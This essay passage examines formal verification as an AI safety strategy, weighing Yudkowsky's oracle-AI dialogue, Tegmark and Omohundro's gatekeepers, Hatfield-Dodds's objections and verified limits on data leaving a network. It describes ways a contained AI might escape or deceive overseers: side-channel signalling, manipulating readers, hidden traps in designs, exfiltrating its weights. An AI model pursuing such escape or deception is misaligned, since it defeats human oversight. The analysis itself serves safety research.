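The risk of a wrong specification also grows with the number of components. If a system needs 20 components, each with its own specification, and each specification has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64 per cent. If all 20 only have to satisfy one shared definition of memory safety, only that definition has to be right, and the chance of an error stays at 5 per cent. This is a good reason to prefer general properties, even though they guarantee less about each component.

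Verifying one part of an otherwise unverified system guarantees only the property proved about that part. A proof may show that the water plant's controller commands the valve to close whenever the reading reaches 90 per cent. But if the commands pass through an unverified office computer, an intruder there can send the valve a different command without making the proof about the controller false. A proof about the valve also cannot reduce the risk that another machine adds too much chlorine.

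### An oracle that only proves theorems

These calculations assume that people know of a component worth specifying, which Yudkowsky questioned in a short dialogue. In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an oracle AI, which would only answer questions, because it seems safer than one that acts in the world. Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm, and Alice tightens the restrictions each time.

1. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for its answers. Bob objects that it might send signals by controlling the currents in its own circuits, and that it could manipulate the people who read its answers.
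2. Alice limits each answer to a few bits, sent at a fixed time. She would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world past the danger from AI. Bob points out that an AI with the wrong goals could recommend the policy that leads to a hostile AI, and nobody would be able to tell.
3. Alice lets the AI output only proofs of theorems that people have fixed in advance. The proofs must use Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 1 if it's valid and 0 if it isn't, and people then destroy the verifier with thermite.

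Bob agrees that the third version might be safe. The AI's advice about policies could also have been a single bit, but nobody could have checked it. In the third version, the verifier outputs 1 only if the AI has found a valid proof, so the AI can withhold a proof but can't make people believe a false theorem.

Bob then says that the machine is useless, because someone has to name a theorem whose proof would make the world safer. Alice suggests the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and adds that the machine could advance mathematics by two centuries. Bob replies that researchers on the theory of safe AI almost never have an exact theorem that needs only a proof. Most of their work is finding out what to prove, so he thinks the machine would have saved them a week or a month at most.

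Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest theorems too. For example, it might outline an AI that can safely approve its successors and then prove something about the design. Bob thinks this brings the danger back, because the AI would again have a lot of freedom in what it told people and could hide a trap in the design that the theorem didn't cover.

Bob sets a high standard, since he wants a result that would by itself get the world out of danger, for instance by stopping other people's AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. A verified firewall for a water system would be useful but wouldn't meet that standard. He is right to be unimpressed if the main danger is one AI that can overwhelm every defence at once. But if the main danger is a long series of attacks on ordinary software, many useful theorems are easy to name, and engineers have already named some for AlphaProof Code's work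 on Signal.

A verified component is also less contained than Alice's oracle. If the verifier output only 0 or 1, people could learn that a firewall with the right property exists, but they would need its code to install it. A one-megabyte program contains 8 million bits. A proof of uniqueness, where possible, removes the AI's choice over those bits. Otherwise, people get a useful component partly by giving up most of the protection that made Bob call the oracle safe.

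### The Riemann hypothesis, proved

Alice's example is no longer hypothetical. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the reasons for certifying Levent Alpöge's proof a day after its release in November 2026. By then dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

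The proof has since become much shorter. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two new versions, published on 25 November. One has about 300,000 lines and aims to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version a day later and found no errors. (Alpöge had also mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but he later said that this was a joke.)

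The result therefore looks secure, but mathematicians are only beginning to understand it. Rubinstein has used several AI systems to write a 265-page account of the ideas, which still has gaps. International Business Times quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as "super excited" but also reports him saying that no human fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement historic and expects that the proof will be arduous for people to understand. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution but hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

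The proof supports Alice on one point. People can now rely on a very deep theorem even though a machine produced much of its proof and they can't yet follow the argument. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released his own paper on the hypothesis immediately after Alpöge's announcement and said his paper was incomplete. No checker can settle the status of a paper written in the usual way, as his is, so other mathematicians will have to read it.

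The episode doesn't test whether Alice's oracle would be safe, because nobody contained Claude in that way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a close collaboration. Alpöge read Claude's suggestions throughout, which is what Bob wanted to prevent. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of that proof used calculus in a way that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

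Alpöge then published the proof. The files total roughly 239 million bytes, or 1.9 billion bits, whereas Alice would have let out one bit. Mathematicians immediately began using more AI to help shorten and explain the proof. They value a proof largely for its ideas, so a verifier that returned only a 1 would have left out most of what they wanted. People who commission components will have similar reasons to ask for more than the verdict, such as an explanation of the design or a proof another AI can repair.

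Bob's main objection also still holds, because the proof has not made the world any safer from AI. It turns many results that depended on the hypothesis into established theorems, but it has no immediate practical applications. For example, one fast method of testing whether a number is prime was known to be reliable only if the general version of the hypothesis was true, but in 2002 three computer scientists published a fast test that doesn't need the hypothesis.

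The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that, when researchers on safe AI have an agreed statement to prove, finding the proof may no longer be the main obstacle. It doesn't show how often they will have such a statement, because the hypothesis had one long before it was proved.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro would not accept that the useful theorems are so few. They want machines all over the world to demand proofs before they act, and they argue that nothing else can guarantee control of AGI. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

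1. An AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world.
2. If a system has no proof of safety, it very probably has weaknesses, and a hostile AGI will find and exploit them.
3. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.
4. People can check a proof cheaply on simple, reliable hardware, whether or not they trust the AI that wrote it.
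5. If every dangerous machine refuses to act without a valid proof of safety, people don't have to understand or trust the AI that gives it instructions.

The last step is the gatekeeper strategy. Tegmark and Omohundro apply it to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. Gatekeepers could stop the group at several points, because the design program would not produce the virus, the processors would not run an uncertified program, the DNA machine would reject the order, and the drones would not fly. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the processors that run AGI and the factories that make them. They compare the resulting rules to drug regulation, except that the hardware would enforce them automatically.

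The argument is strongest as a comparison between proof and testing, because an AI more capable than the testers may think of attacks they never tried. But step 3 treats "provably impossible" as impossible in reality, when it always means impossible according to some model. The Spectre attack, for example, read data that was out of reach according to a valid proof about the processor's instructions. If a hostile AGI finds every weakness, as stated in step 2, it will also find the model's false assumptions. The argument therefore gives good reasons to use proofs wherever people can state what they need, but it doesn't show that proofs would be enough.

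Step 2 also goes too far for simple systems. A padlock on a valve has no proof of safety, but an AI without a body may still be unable to open it. The inference is reasonable for large programs, because most of those without a proof have exploitable faults.

Someone also has to install the gatekeepers, and Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards that all makers of powerful hardware would have to follow. One country that kept making unrestricted processors could supply everyone who wanted to avoid the checks. Omohundro wrote in 2025 that even small models running on phones might soon be able to do harm, in which case rules about large data centres would miss much of the danger. He concluded that the machines an AI might attack need protection of their own. ARIA's programme later moved in a similar direction when it dropped a strategy built around one guarded facility.

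Using several gatekeepers could reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose the terrorists have to get past five of them, and each has a 20 per cent chance of letting them through. If the failures are independent, all five fail about once in 3,000 attempts. But if all five rely on the same list of dangerous viruses, and the list has a 20 per cent chance of omitting the terrorists' virus, the terrorists have at least a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, even if every gatekeeper has been proved to follow the list.

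### Infrastructure and agreements between rivals

Ammann makes a more modest case for the Guaranteed Safe AI framework. She thinks it deserves serious investment as one part of a portfolio, for AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not so capable that it could discover new laws of physics by computation alone. She doesn't claim that the framework could contain an AI beyond that level, because such an AI might find ways to act that no world model included.

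Each verified application would be narrow, but Ammann expects generality to come from the process that produces them, since people could use the same process for a power grid, a supply chain and a research laboratory. Hatfield-Dodds has said he would love to see a demonstration project. There are now several good ones for software, including the work on Signal and SymCrypt, but still none for large physical applications.

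Her strongest example is the security of critical infrastructure. A proof helps defenders more than attackers because it can rule out a whole class of attacks before anyone has thought of them, whereas an AI that finds bugs helps both equally, since both can run it on the same program. If the software in hospitals, banks and power stations had such proofs, a rogue AI or a criminal using an AI would find much less to exploit, whoever had built the AI. This benefit doesn't require solving the harder problem of specifying what an AI should want.

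Readers of her argument disagreed about whether this counts as AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds thought better software security would be great but was not really an AI safety agenda. Another reader replied that a hostile government might steal a copy of a very capable AI that was safe in its developer's hands and use it for something else. This reader thought leading developers were nowhere near able to prevent such a theft. If that is right, a verified barrier around the AI's parameters would matter for safety, even though verifying it proves nothing about how the AI behaves.

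Ammann also sees a use for proofs between rivals who don't trust each other. Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computation either may use to train an AI. Each could require the other's data centres to prove that they have kept to the limit. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why, would let them do this without disclosing their programs or data. Tests and inspections could provide similar evidence, but the inspectors would probably have to see commercial or military secrets.

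This may be one of the most valuable uses of proof, because the property is a number that people can define and each side wants the other to be bound by it. But a proof about ten declared data centres doesn't cover a hidden eleventh one. Inspectors would also have to check that the chips in the declared centres match the formal description, though proofs could reduce how much else they need to see.

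### The case against relying on it

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety work, but he objected to the idea that it could replace that work. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs, and did much of a PhD on related questions.

He began by saying that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The largest network in the 2026 competition was far smaller than that, which supports his claim.

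He thinks putting a world model and a verifier around the AI doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why, which in the sum at the start means working on the 5 and the 2 per cent. That is sensible advice, but people don't have to choose as sharply as he suggests. Writing down W is a way of asking what could go wrong, and once AI can supply the proof, experts have more time to work on the assumptions.

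Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is that verified software will have to compete with machine learning. Some supporters of verification would have AI write conventional software with proofs, and use that software instead of deploying a general AI. He welcomes the software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so companies will still use it for those and someone will still have to deal with its risks. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, illustrates why some tasks are hard to program conventionally. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually turn the method into a program, but she can't write down how she recognises her mother.

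Omohundro answers that an AI without goals of its own can solve any problem people want solved by taking a formal statement of the problem and returning a solution with a proof. This is plausible for the rocket, but for recognising faces it assumes a formal statement that nobody can supply. A reader asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used very capable AI only where they could prove its answers correct and unique. Nobody seems to have a good estimate. If the fraction is small, developers will be under strong pressure to drop the restriction, and the method won't provide much safety if few people use it.

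Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that restricted tools won't stay restricted. A user can turn a tool into an agent with a short loop of ordinary code that prompts the tool for the best action, written as commands for a robot, then runs the commands and repeats. A gatekeeper on the robot could block any command that lacks a proof, but no proof about the tool can ensure that the robot's owner installs the gatekeeper and leaves it on.

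He objects to advocates who use closed domains to argue that the strategy is feasible and open ones, such as conversation, to argue that it is important. This objection suggests a fair test for any claim about the strategy, which is whether anyone can specify the task that makes the claim sound urgent. A verified messaging library passes this test, but a guarantee that a general assistant will never manipulate its users, though important, fails it because nobody knows how to state that guarantee.

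### One layer among several

Many people who work on verification accept most of these objections and still want to do the work. One of them compared verification to a slice of Swiss cheese, which has holes but can be stacked with other slices that cover them. He added that if his colleagues agreed, "guaranteed safe" was the wrong name, because a guarantee suggests there are no holes. Another reader distinguished the method, which aims to have no holes within its limits, from the whole portfolio of several imperfect layers.

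A safety layer is more valuable when it misses different problems from the other layers. A proof checker fails differently from an AI reviewer, because a persuasive argument can't get it to accept a false step. But it will miss a bad specification, which a human reviewer or a test might catch. People who use proofs as one layer therefore have good reason to keep testing and monitoring. A guarantee that depends on assumptions still needs monitoring, although Hatfield-Dodds remarked that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee.

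Nearly everyone in this debate supports some verification, but they disagree about how much of the danger lies where people can write a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro think enough of the danger passes through machines such as processors and DNA synthesisers that gatekeepers could control the rest. Hatfield-Dodds expects much of it to remain with general AI systems that people will use because nothing else works as well.

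### What experts expect from it now

The Singapore Consensus gives some idea of what a broader group expects. Its two editions came out of international meetings on AI safety research held in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. The 2025 edition describes formal verification as giving a 100 per cent guarantee under specified assumptions. Both editions state that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

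The 2026 document is more reserved than the 2025 one. In 2025, "guaranteed safety by design" had its own section, which covered verified programs, world models with formal guarantees and systems built from verified parts. In 2026, these ideas get a few sentences in a passage on quantitative verification, which also says the methods are not common or practical for advanced AI. The contributors also added a chapter on society's resilience to AI failures, because they thought the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Tegmark sat on the steering committee, but the document doesn't repeat his claim that proof is the only path. Texts that need so many people's agreement tend to leave out strong claims, so the document's caution is weak evidence against him.

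The contributors do see a role for proofs about the things around an AI, such as the code it writes, the software that connects it to its tools and the measures that contain it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, based on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry and government. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, behind measures such as sharing information about incidents and controlling what AI agents have permission to do. Formal verification is not among its ten most cost-effective priorities.

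Their reason for including it is that AI agents are becoming too numerous and too fast for people to watch. They propose several properties that engineers could prove:

- an agent can't send more than a set amount of data out of a network;
- programs that share a computer can't pass information to each other faster than a set rate;
- a data centre's network carries messages only along permitted routes;
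- an AI's rewrite of a program behaves like the original and is no less secure;
- the record of what the agents did is complete, and nobody has altered it.

Trivet already does the fourth item on the list for small pieces of compiler code, and engineers have verified the seL4 kernel, which keeps programs apart. The other items are mostly still plans. Gekker and colleagues think AI-written code could make such proofs affordable, but they warn that a system too restrictive to use won't protect anyone, and they acknowledge that verification can't remove every risk. They disclose that their recommendation on formal verification could benefit a company one of them co-founded, which sells tools for overseeing AI agents. Independent reviewers at RAND, a research institute, examined the work with that conflict in mind.

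The limit on outgoing data illustrates the safety such a proof would provide. Suppose a developer's AI has a trillion parameters stored as one byte each, or a terabyte in total. If a verified network lets out at most a gigabyte a day, a thief or the AI itself would need 1,000 days to send a full copy through it, which gives the developer's staff a good chance of noticing. This estimate assumes that nobody carries out a disk and that the data can't be compressed much. The AI could also still send a gigabyte of anything else each day, and a stolen password or a command to open a valve takes up only a few bytes.
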